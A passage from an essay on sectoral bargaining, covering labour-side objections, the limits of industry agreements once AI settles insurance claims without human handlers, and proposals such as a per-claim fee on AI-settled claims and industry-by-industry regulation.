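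Some objections come from the labour side. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Offer of Sectoral Bargaining Is a Trick* warns that unions might accept a new, weaker legal category of worker in exchange for industry talks, and calls the likely result "collective begging". Rhinehart questions whether workers will join a union if they receive the negotiated terms regardless. French unions have kept nearly universal coverage with few members, but coverage that depends on the government can disappear when policy changes, as it did in Portugal.

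### If AI replaces labour everywhere

An industry agreement sets wages but cannot make firms hire anyone. A new firm that settles every claim with AI can sign an agreement with a $62,400 minimum and never pay it, because it employs no claims handlers.

Industry bodies can help workers move into new jobs. German unions and employers jointly revise apprenticeship courses as technology changes, and some evidence suggests that collective agreements lead firms to train more apprentices. But retraining claims handlers helps only if another occupation needs them.

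The union could ask for a fee on each claim that AI settles instead of a payment for each worker. At $5 a claim, an industry-wide fee would raise $5.25m a year from 1,050,000 claims, much as the dockers' container royalty raises money from cargo. The firm without handlers would also have to pay. Insurers could avoid the fee by running the AI themselves, unless it covered them too. A fee that covered insurers would effectively be a tax, which only a government could impose.

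According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cynthia Estlund argues that automation has already weakened American workers' bargaining power, so states should regulate conditions industry by industry and give workers a part in writing the rules. Such rules could support people who still have jobs but lack the power to bargain. People whose work AI had taken over completely would have to get their income from public benefits or part ownership of the machines.
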